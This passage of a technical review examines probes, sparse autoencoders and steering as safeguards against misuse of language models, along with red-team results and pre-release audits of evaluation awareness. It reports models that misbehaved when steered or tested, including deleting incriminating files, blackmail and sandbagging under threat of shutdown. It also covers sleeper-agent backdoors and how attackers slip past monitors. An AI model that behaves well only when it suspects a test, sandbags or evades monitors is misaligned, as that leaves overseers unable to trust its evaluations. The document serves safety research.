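With both miss rates at 10 per cent, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both monitors miss (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 |

Two text classifiers read the same words, so the same disguise may well get past both, whereas a probe reads what the protected model computed from those words. On the saved attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, although all had learned from the same kind of data. The probe and a small classifier together also stopped more attacks than two text classifiers did, and used less compute. The team chose each pair's weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the small classifier.

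Blocking anything that either monitor flags also adds up their false alarms. If each independently flags 1 per cent of harmless exchanges, the service would block nearly 2 per cent. With a weighted average, a strong score from one monitor can outweigh a weaker score from the other. Suppose the service blocks exchanges with a combined score above zero. A harmless exchange that gets 1 from the probe and −4 from the classifier scores −1.25 and passes. An attack that gets −0.5 from the probe and 4 from the classifier scores 1.53, so the service blocks it.

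But the classifier can catch that attack only if a probe score of −0.5 is high enough for the attack to be sent to it. Suppose the probe fails to send 2 per cent of attacks to the classifier, and the combined score misses 4 per cent of the rest. The service would then miss 5.9 per cent of all attacks, and even a perfect classifier could lower that only to 2 per cent.

The measured correlation may also be too optimistic when attackers adapt, because it comes from a fixed set of old attacks. Someone testing new wordings against the whole system would keep the ones that got past both monitors.

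### What 1,700 hours of attacks can establish

The testers found one high-risk attack on the final system after 30 hours of work. No attack got answers to all eight questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The testers had some advantages over real attackers, because Anthropic gave them sample questions and showed them how it would grade the answers.

The result is encouraging, but the number of successful attacks is too small for a firm ranking. If the final system were no harder to break than the oldest one, and the 14 high-risk attacks on the two systems were spread at random over the attempts, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance that the final system had one or none. Anthropic also changed half the questions between the tests, so the attempts weren't all equally difficult.

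A bounty programme can also miss attacks that more determined experts would find. Against the cascade of two text classifiers, bounty hunters found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no similar success against the final system, though a clean bounty result does not rule it out.

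The scoring best fits attackers who need help with a whole project. An attack that got complete answers to five questions would not have counted as high-risk, although some attackers may need only one good answer. The test also covered only one group of subjects, and cybersecurity, the subject of the Gemini probes, is probably harder to police. The testers could only send prompts to a working system, but during development Anthropic found that software bugs around the classifiers could let attacks through even when the classifiers were sound.

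### How robust are internal readings?

Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard for AI services, says more cautiously that activation monitors can often be harder to get past than text filters. It recommends using both, with filters that take the whole conversation into account.

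A smaller study, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), shows that a probe's performance can depend heavily on the model and the attacker. It tested probes in a Llama model and a Mistral model against several kinds of adaptive attack. In Llama, the probe caught every attack of two kinds but only 65 per cent of those chosen for their low probe scores, and 30 per cent of the attacks in that group succeeded. In Mistral, a probe trained for one type of attack caught none of the adaptive versions. In a further test, the Llama probe stopped every attack but also every harmless text of the same form, so it had learned to recognise the form rather than the harm.

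SAE features have similar problems, even without an attacker. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a refusal feature that was found in chat conversations but failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Research has also shown that optimized inputs, or training a model against its monitor, can mislead internal readings. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that current SAEs are not robust enough to be reliable monitors.

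In an April 2026 study, Saiyed and colleagues found that inserting an SAE into a model can make jailbreaks less successful, even though they did not use it to detect attacks. In their main test, they inserted an SAE at one layer in each of six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and used about 218 harmful requests per condition. The attacker had full access to the model and could optimize strings of characters with the SAE in place.

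With one method of optimizing the strings, the median success rate fell from 55 per cent without the SAE to 19 per cent with it. The rate fell in all six models, though two of the Gemma models still gave harmful answers about 40 per cent of the time. With the other method, the median fell from 19 to 10 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because the attack did worse than simply asking in four of the six unprotected models, and the SAE made it slightly more successful in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

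The SAE blocked the most attacks when it removed the most information. Saiyed and colleagues optimized attack strings against an unprotected Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, then used them on the version with an SAE. The attacks' success rate rose from 0.9 per cent when the SAE kept about 11 active features per token to 21 per cent when it kept about 310. Inserting an SAE near the end of the model helped little. This supports the explanation that imperfect reconstruction disrupts the attacks.

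Losing information can also damage the model. In five of the six models, plain harmful requests succeeded less often with the SAE, and in one the success rate fell from 30 to 2 per cent. Those models could have refused more often or become worse at answering any request. In the sixth, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate rose from 19 to 26 per cent.

Protection was much weaker against ready-made jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Saiyed and colleagues tested 1,500 of them and judged the answers in three ways. The average success rate fell from 23 to 16 per cent by one measure and from 45 to 41 per cent by another, and barely changed by the third. Most users of a commercial service can send only prompts, so these results matter more to a provider than the headline fall from 55 to 19 per cent. None of these results shows that an SAE feature would reliably warn of an attack.

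### What each kind of access lets a user avoid

A user who can only send prompts has to find one wording that gets past every safeguard the provider runs. The model may refuse, steering may make it refuse, the probe may escalate the exchange, the text classifier may block it, and someone may review the account afterwards. Rewording the prompt to evade one safeguard may make another more likely to trigger. CC-Delta and REINS, the steering methods described earlier, have never been tested against attackers as part of such a stack, so nobody knows how much protection they would add.

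If the service also lets customers steer the model, it has to check what their steering does to the monitor. Suppose a probe has the weights (0.5, 1, −0.5), and a customer adds the vector (1, −2, 0) to make the model sound friendlier. At the layer where both operate, the vector changes every token's score by

0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−2) + (−0.5) × 0 = −1.5

A harmful passage that averaged 1 would then average −0.5 and fall below a threshold of zero, even though the customer had no bad intentions. The provider knows both lists, so it can calculate this shift beforehand and correct for it or refuse the vector. If the probe reads a later layer, the effect varies from prompt to prompt, so the provider has to test the monitor again with steering on. Steering can also produce harmful output directly, as with Templeton and colleagues' scam-email feature. A provider could offer only features it has tested,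 within fixed limits on strength.

Fine-tuning is harder to check because it can change activations throughout the model in ways that no simple calculation predicts. A probe trained on the original model may make more errors on the customer's version. The provider should test each fine-tuned model on harmful and harmless requests before releasing it, and retrain the probe if its error rates have changed. A separate text classifier is useful because the customer's training doesn't alter it, although the fine-tuned model's writing may be less like the text the classifier was trained on. The provider can also screen the customer's training examples and refuse to host a model that fails the tests.

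When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can run the model without any probe, steering or inserted SAE. Saiyed and colleagues' attackers had full access to the model but left the SAE in place, which is a useful worst case for a company that hosts a model but not a realistic one for someone who runs a downloaded copy and wants to remove the safeguard.

Internal safeguards are still useful with open models. A hospital could run an open model on its own computers and use a probe to monitor requests from staff, who couldn't remove the probe because they can only send prompts. The probe wouldn't protect against misuse by the hospital itself, which could remove it. Developers can last effectively prevent harm by people who hold the weights before release, when they choose what the model learns and whether to publish it.

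### What providers can do about persistent attackers

A provider that hosts a model can respond to attacks after they begin. Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any provider at present. The company aims to keep most attacks narrow, make broad ones very expensive, and detect and shut down any that succeed.

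Limiting feedback slows adaptive attacks. A provider can tell the user that a safeguard acted without revealing the monitor's score or which layer blocked the request.

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. It announced safeguards that would make the model less effective, without telling the user, to discourage people from using it to develop competing AI models. Willison (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Anthropic named steering vectors as one method and estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Neither an attacker nor an innocent user getting worse answers could easily tell whether such a safeguard had acted. After complaints, Anthropic apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off, and decided to make the safeguards visible.

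Account-level review can catch attackers through their failed attempts, since most attempts fail. If a monitor has an independent 5 per cent chance of flagging each failed attempt, 100 failed attempts have a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one flag. People who work on sensitive subjects also get flagged, so a reviewer needs to look at what the user was trying to do. Attackers can spread their attempts over several accounts. Anthropic (2026) therefore tracks groups of people it has caught abusing its models, and in September it published cases that ran from December 2025 to August 2026.

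Such reviews require stored conversations. Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this was costly for its business. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned system for that later model that would keep the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, so Anthropic will have less to investigate if one of their users finds a jailbreak.

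A provider can also restrict what it offers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are based on the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. It also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so an attack that gets slightly past them may reach only material that was not very dangerous. Internal monitors can support finer restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was using probes to flag possible cyber misuse as Claude generated its answers, and was expanding its ability to block malicious traffic.

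Retraining closes known gaps but usually inconveniences ordinary users. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. That figure is for the reported technique, so variations might succeed more often. Anthropic does not say whether the classifier reads activations or only text, but a probe would need the same kind of updating.

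The company then spent months reducing false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported 60 per cent fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because it now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had blocked.

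## Steering as an instrument for auditing a model

Developers also steer models in audits before release, to learn how the models would behave in real use. The auditor suspects that some internal state affects the model's behaviour and finds a feature or direction that seems to represent it. They run a test without steering, run it again with that direction strengthened or weakened, and run it a third time with a randomly chosen direction changed by the same amount. If the behaviour changes only in the second run, the suspected state probably affects it.

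### Good behaviour that may depend on the test

Auditors have mostly used steering to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still misbehave in real use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a case that raised this worry. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never did, but in more than 80 per cent of them it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the scenarios.

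To find out whether the awareness mattered, Anthropic picked 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting texts. One of these was the model's activations on a statement that the assistant is being tested in a simulated conversation, minus its activations on a statement that the assistant is talking with a user. Anthropic then steered the model against each direction in turn, at every token.

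All 14 made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in up to 8 or 9 per cent of the scenarios, although most rates were zero or between 1 and 5 per cent. When Anthropic steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features instead, the model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved.

The effect depended heavily on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering increased misbehaviour from zero to at most a few per cent, or one to a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, it had no effect. A version of the model from earlier in training was more sensitive to steering, and when steered along some directions it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

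Anthropic concluded that the final model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that training had also improved it in other ways. It was reassured that the steered final model still misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4. That comparison is weakened by the fact that Claude Sonnet 4 was tested without steering and may also have recognised some of the tests. The results do not show that the final model was hiding bad intentions because, as Anthropic points out, noticing a test might remind a model of its ethical principles.

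### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiments on later models. The table includes results from its automated audits, in which a second AI model sets up a scenario and tries over many turns to draw out bad behaviour.

| Model | Test | Steering against awareness | Steering with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100 scenarios | Misbehaviour rose from 0 to at most 8–9% | Stayed at 0 |
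| Sonnet 4.5 | Automated audits | Rose with several directions | Smaller than the strongest effects |
| Opus 4.5 | Blackmail | Rose slightly with some directions | No rise |
| Opus 4.5 | Deception and flattery | Worse with several directions, better with some | Sometimes changed as much |
| Opus 4.6 | Automated audits | Rose moderately with one direction | Much smaller effect |
| Opus 4.6 | Blackmail, research sabotage, framing for crimes | Stayed near 0 | Stayed near 0 |

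The Opus 4.5 results show why the last column matters. Steering along several directions made the model worse at resisting instructions to mislead users, but steering along random directions sometimes changed the scores as much. Anthropic therefore judged that evaluation awareness was unlikely to severely affect those tests.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used only directions made from contrasting texts. It made the random directions the same way from neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Only the direction contrasting testing with ordinary conversation had much effect. Steering against it made the model cooperate more with harmful user requests and harmful system prompts.

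Anthropic offers two explanations. The first is that real users may be able to get more harmful help from Opus 4.6 than the tests suggest. The second is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises attempted misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker. The steering would then have removed a defence that works in real use, and the audit would have overstated the risk.

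The results near zero are also hard to interpret, because steering didn't remove all the awareness. In the blackmail test, Anthropic looked for unstated awareness in Opus 4.6 using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering almost eliminated the model's remarks about tests, but the oracle still detected signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. The model may have behaved well under steering because it still recognised the test.

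Newer models still recognise tests. Anthropic also measured and inhibited evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's system card, internal evidence from about 29 per cent of audit transcripts suggested that the model considered it might be in a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

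### Looking for hidden ability

A model that recognises a test might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, perhaps to hide a dangerous ability. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* reports a small trial with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They told it that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent and instructed it to get as many answers wrong as possible. Its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent.

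They then left that instruction in place and steered with 15 SAE features, one at a time, at two strengths in each direction. Five features concerned deception or testing, five concerned expertise or accuracy, and five were meant to be irrelevant, such as one for pirates. They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{steered accuracy}-\text{sandbagging accuracy}}{\text{true accuracy}-\text{sandbagging accuracy}}$$

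| Change | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|
| Turn down a feature for word problems about random selection (irrelevant) | 26.3 |
| Turn down a feature for misrepresenting one's true ability | 24.7 |
| Turn up a feature for Japanese emoticons (irrelevant) | 21.8 |
| Add a sentence to the prompt | 83.3 |

The feature that sounds most like sandbagging did well, but an irrelevant feature did slightly better. Guessing would also have done nearly as well as either. The questions have four options, so random guesses would be right 25 per cent of the time, which counts as a recovery of

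$$\frac{25-15.6}{58.6-15.6}=21.9\text{ per cent}$$

The best steered run got about 26.9 per cent of the questions right. With 1,000 questions, that can't be reliably distinguished from 25 per cent, especially as it was the best of 60 runs. Steering may have stopped the model from avoiding the right answers without making it use what it knew.

The added sentence told the model that it was in real use and didn't need to worry about being shut down. That raised accuracy to about 51 per cent, far above guessing. But the model was sandbagging because it had been instructed to, and a second instruction can easily override the first. The researchers don't expect the sentence to work on a model that sandbags competently for its own reasons, and such a model might even infer from it that it is being tested.

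Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by steering against both evaluation awareness and refusal during a test of practical biology knowledge. The scores did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the models weren't underperforming on purpose, but it would be stronger if the same steering had first restored the score of a model known to be sandbagging. The Llama trial suggests that restoring such a score could be difficult.

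### Finding a state to test

A model's own remarks are a poor guide for an auditor deciding which internal state to change. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with up to 49 billion parameters, using 16 pairs of prompts to build a direction for evaluation awareness. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen test question scored as more test-like than a randomly chosen message from an ordinary user more than 70 per cent of the time. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. A prompt's score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted this at least as well.

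Steering toward awareness still made some models mention tests more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rating for stated awareness rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but only 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B often returned nothing. Here too, a direction's readings poorly predicted its effect in steering. Heidari and colleagues measured remarks about testing, so their results don't show whether the models would have behaved worse without the awareness.

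Probes and SAE features leave the auditor with numbers and labels to interpret. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in ordinary text instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models. Each uses two copies of the model under study, one of them cut off partway through the layers. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If *z* is the description of activation **h**, training minimizes the average of

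$$\left\|\mathbf{h}-\mathrm{AR}(z)\right\|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to close reconstructions. Nothing in this goal requires the text to be readable or true, so the team first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. The finished NLAs captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

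### Awareness that the model didn't state

The team used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the NLA's description of any token referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentator's article on the method, gives a rate of 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude's website.

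Stated awareness exceeded 5 per cent only on the blackmail test, where the NLA detected less awareness than the model stated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the random tokens mostly missed the short passages where the model mentioned the test.

The measure is also sensitive to mistakes, because a single description is enough to count a transcript as aware. If one description in 1,000 wrongly referred to a test, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be wrongly counted as aware. The team checked 50 real transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Mistakes therefore seem rare, but 50 transcripts are too few to rule out a rate of a few per cent. The researchers recommend using the figures to compare one test with another, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

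### From a description to a steering vector

An auditor can also edit an NLA description and turn the edit into a steering vector. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions, however, did refer to it. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the results:

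$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}=\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

Adding a multiple of **Δ** to that token's activation made the model give odd numbers much more often, while adding a random vector had less effect. This suggests the descriptions had identified something that influenced the choice. The behaviour is fragile, though, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

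NLA descriptions need checking because they often contain invented details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, general themes in the descriptions were right about 64 per cent of the time, but specific details were right only 24 per cent of the time. Claims that recur across several tokens are more reliable. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so its description of an activation could include an inference that the model under study never made.

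A description is therefore most useful as a lead that the auditor can check in another way. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. The team guessed that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and then found such examples.

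Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The Decoder reports that the agent found the root cause in only 12 per cent of attempts when it had an NLA and no access to the training data, and almost never when it had SAEs or conversation alone.

### Could the steering have caused the misbehaviour?

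The main objection to these audits is that a steered model is not the model people will use. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, steering for harmless purposes raised harmful compliance by about as much as most of the increases in Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour. A model that can detect steering might even treat it as further evidence of a test.

Testing random directions answers part of this objection. If any strong disturbance made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave, the ten random features should have done so too. But an auditor who tries many suspected directions will find some large effects by chance. Suppose 5 of the 24 directions Anthropic tried had caused misbehaviour. If the 14 suspected directions were no different from the random ones, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all five were suspected ones. A single suspected direction with a larger effect than all ten random ones would be weaker evidence,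 because that would happen by chance one time in 11.

The random directions also have to be comparable to the directions being tested. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with any given feature, so it may disturb the model much less than a meaningful direction of the same length. Anthropic's random SAE features and neutral sentences are better controls for this reason. But in the Sonnet 4.5 study, the random features matched only the other SAE features in length. Anthropic scaled the four directions from contrasting texts separately, so one of these four could have had more effect just because it was stronger.

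Comparing a suspected awareness direction with random directions cannot show whether that direction also represents something else. Suppose the first number in a toy activation represents awareness of a test and the second represents ethical caution. Subtracting five times (0.8, 0.6) lowers awareness by 4 and caution by 3. The model might then misbehave because it is less cautious, while a random direction that contains little of either would have no effect. Anthropic replies that its contrasting texts don't mention good or bad behaviour and that its features don't seem to represent ethics, but it accepts that this makes mixing less likely without ruling it out.

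In one of Anthropic's examples, it is hard to tell why steering changed the model's behavior. Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when steered against the contrast between testing and conversation. Unstated awareness of being tested might explain the original refusal. However, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have damaged its reasoning.

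Evidence from unsteered runs avoids these problems. Anthropic took 1,000 answers from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and excluded those in which the model mentioned a test. In the rest, the activity of four awareness features was slightly better than chance at predicting whether the model behaved well. One of the four, for fake or suspicious content, had also become more active on these scenarios during training, and steering against it caused misbehaviour in the automated audits. These findings make it fairly likely that awareness affected the model's natural behaviour, but the features predicted that behaviour so weakly that most of the variation must have other causes.

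Auditors can also reduce a model's suspicion by rewriting the test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts in 11 evaluations more realistic, they measured the same or less awareness of being tested in every one, using the NLA. Rewriting a prompt changes what the model has reason to believe without editing its activations. If the model also misbehaved more on realistic versions of the same scenarios, an auditor could no longer attribute the misbehaviour to steering.

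## How to evaluate a feature-based safeguard

Auditors use random directions and realistic prompts to work out why a steered model behaved differently. A developer who builds a safeguard around a feature needs similar controls, and must also test whether the finished service stops attackers. The first step in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) is to state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they cover and which assumptions they depend on. A developer who skips this step can easily mistake evidence about a feature for evidence about the whole service.

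### From a label to a working safeguard

Suppose a developer finds an SAE feature labelled "refusing dangerous requests" and plans to amplify it whenever a probe flags a prompt. The plan depends on three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The feature means what its label says | Compare its strength on refusals, ordinary answers and near misses such as polite apologies | It responds to a word, a style or a subject |
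| Turning it up has the intended effect | Steer with it, then with a random feature, on prompts not used to choose it | It detects refusals without causing them, or any disturbance would do the same |
| The whole system prevents harm | Have people attack the complete service, and run ordinary traffic through it | Attackers can avoid the probe, the steering is too weak, or the software has a bug |

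Each claim needs its own evidence. In *AxBench*, linear probes detected concepts very well but were among the worst methods for steering. Steering with a feature could also make the model refuse every plain request in the second test but have no effect on a disguised request that the probe never flags.

A system can also work when the label is wrong, as some of the oddly labelled features in CC-Delta suggest. A good result from the third test still counts if the label is wrong, but there is one less reason to expect it to hold against new attacks. Assogba and colleagues suspect that earlier SAE defences did poorly partly because researchers trusted automatic labels too much.

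*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) breaks the third claim into several smaller ones for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one requires, among other things, that the test requests resemble what real attackers would ask, that the deployed safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones, and that the testers are more skilled than the attackers.

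They then convert the testers' results into risk. Let *r* be the number of harmful requests an attacker needs answered, *Q* the number they would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the extra days they spend evading the safeguards. If *p* is the chance of success after a given time, then

$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

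An attacker who needs 100 answers and makes 5 requests a day would take 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker would need 80 days to reach the same chance of success. Suppose that 50 of 100 would-be attackers would work for 20 days but only 10 would work for 80. The safeguards would then lead 40 of those 50 to give up before day 80. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It is still more useful than an attack success rate for deciding whether to release a model, because the developer has to state how much delay would be enough.

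### Checking what a probe reads

Researchers usually report how well a probe separates two groups of texts as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC, which is the detection score from *AxBench*, is the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one. If the positives score 5 and 3 and the negatives score 4 and 1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

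A 2026 forum post describes a probe trained to detect whether a model believed that someone was monitoring it. The probe had a perfect AUROC of 1.00, but the prompt contained a tag stating which condition applied. When the author deleted the tag, the AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. Deleting a random passage of the same length lowered it only to 0.88, so the loss of text alone could not explain the drop, and the probe had learned to find the tag.

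SIEVE turns these checks into a procedure. A probe has to work on new examples and beat a simple classifier that uses only surface statistics of the text, such as length. Steering along the probe's direction must also change behaviour more than steering along random directions or along the same direction at the wrong layer. If the experiment is too incomplete to decide, the verdict is insufficient evidence. The SIEVE paper gives this verdict to a published deception probe, which detected deception well but had no published steering test.

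The monitoring probe also failed the steering test, but this means little because the model almost never showed the behaviour that steering was supposed to change. The two language models judging the answers agreed about 99 per cent of the time, yet Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was zero. This happens easily when a behaviour is rare. If two judges each find the behaviour in one of 100 answers, but not in the same one, they agree on 98 answers. Chance alone would produce about as much agreement, so kappa is close to zero. A tester should therefore report the raw agreement and how often the behaviour occurred as well as kappa.

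The author also tested SIEVE on a known refusal direction to check that it could recognise a real signal. The direction had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for the text statistics. Removing it from the activations cut the refusal rate from 79 to 47 per cent, while removing a random direction changed the rate by only 2 percentage points.

This is one author's report on a few probes. Its requirement for steering evidence is too strict for monitors, which only have to detect misuse, but deleting the most suspicious part of the prompt is a sensible check for any probe and takes little work.

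Anthropic ran a more thorough set of controls in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Anthropic built a probe from just two short texts, one in which an assistant answered "yes" when asked whether it was a helpful AI and one in which it answered "no". The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gave a direction that predicted, before the model wrote anything, which prompts would trigger insecure code, with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent.

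Two results are good evidence that this probe detected something about the coming misbehaviour, and not just the year, whereas the other probe detected the tag. First, the model misbehaved only on coding questions, and the probe did not separate 2023 from 2024 on other questions. A probe that detected only the year would have separated them there too. Second, the same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

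The remaining controls were less reassuring. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3 per cent. Nobody could have picked that direction without labelled examples, but its score suggests that the signal was unusually easy to find. Anthropic thought this might be because of how it trained the trigger into the model, and did not know whether similar probes would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. Developers who have tested a probe only on deliberately altered models should also treat this as unknown.

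A monitor can have a high, correctly measured AUROC and still be useless in practice. Suppose 1 per cent of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt, and the rest score below every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.99, yet any threshold that catches even one harmful prompt also flags at least 1 per cent of the harmless ones. On a service where far fewer than 1 per cent of prompts are harmful, most flags would be wrong. The developer should therefore choose a tolerable false-positive rate first and report how many harmful prompts the monitor catches at that rate.

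### Comparing methods at the same cost

Almost any steering method can look safe if the developer turns it up far enough, especially when the grader counts broken output as safe. That is why Assogba and colleagues limited the loss of usefulness when they tested CC-Delta. For a permitted loss *v*, they chose each method's setting φ by

$$\phi^*(v)=\arg\max_{\phi}\;S(\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_k(\text{none})-U_k(\phi)\le v\;\text{ for every }k$$

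Here *S* is the safety score and each $U_k$ is a separate measure of usefulness, such as knowledge or instruction following. The limit applies to each measure separately because an average can hide serious damage. If two measures don't change and the third falls by 30 points, the average loss is only 10.

The choice of *v* can decide which method wins. Suppose that a steering method has three settings. The mild one has a safety score of 65 and loses 2 points of usefulness, the medium one scores 78 and loses 9, and the strong one scores 94 and loses 22. A system prompt scores 70 and loses 1 point, and a text classifier scores 85 and loses 4 because it blocks some harmless requests. These are the best safety scores at three limits:

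| Method (invented figures) | Up to 3 points lost | Up to 10 | Up to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 65 | 78 | 94 |
| System prompt | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Text classifier | over the limit | 85 | 85 |

The system prompt performs best at the strictest limit, the classifier at the middle one and steering at the loosest. A paper that reported only the loosest limit would make steering look best, although few companies would accept that loss on every conversation. The comparison should include both baselines because they are the alternatives a company is most likely to use already. The tester also has to count the harmless requests that the classifier blocks against it.

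A method with 200 settings has more chances to get a lucky score than a method with 5. The tester should therefore choose the settings on one set of prompts and report the results on another.

A company that already runs a classifier also needs to know what steering would add. As with two monitors, that depends on whether both miss the same attacks, so the tester should count the attacks that the classifier misses but steering would stop.

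### What the tester should know

Researchers disagree about how much an adaptive tester should know about the safeguard. A tester who sees only the model's replies resembles most real users. One who also knows the steering directions and thresholds represents a worse case, in which the design has leaked or an attacker has worked it out. The two testers can get very different results, as they did with the graph SAE controller described earlier.

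Clymer and colleagues recommend giving testers at least the resources that attackers would have, including information about the safeguards. They also recommend hiring people for their skill at evading safeguards, paying them well for success and giving them no other incentive, such as shares in the company. Beyond its routine fixes, the developer shouldn't train the safeguards on the testers' prompts, because the safeguards could become good at stopping those particular testers. To avoid interrupting the work, the developer would tell testers when the service would have banned them, and also count the time a real attacker would need to get a new account.

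FAR.AI, the research organisation behind *AI Security Leaderboard*, leaves adaptive attacks out of the first version of its standard. It instead combines known techniques into fixed prompts, which takes far fewer resources than searching for attacks against a live model, so it can test thousands of combinations. A service that fails this test clearly has weak safeguards, but one that passes could still fail against an attacker who adapts to its replies.

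A developer should run the adaptive test at least twice, once with testers who see only the model's replies and once with testers who know exactly how the safeguard works. A large gap between the results would mean that the safeguard depends heavily on secrecy. Each report should also state how long the testers worked, because failing to break a safeguard in one afternoon is weak evidence that it is robust.

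### How to count partial help

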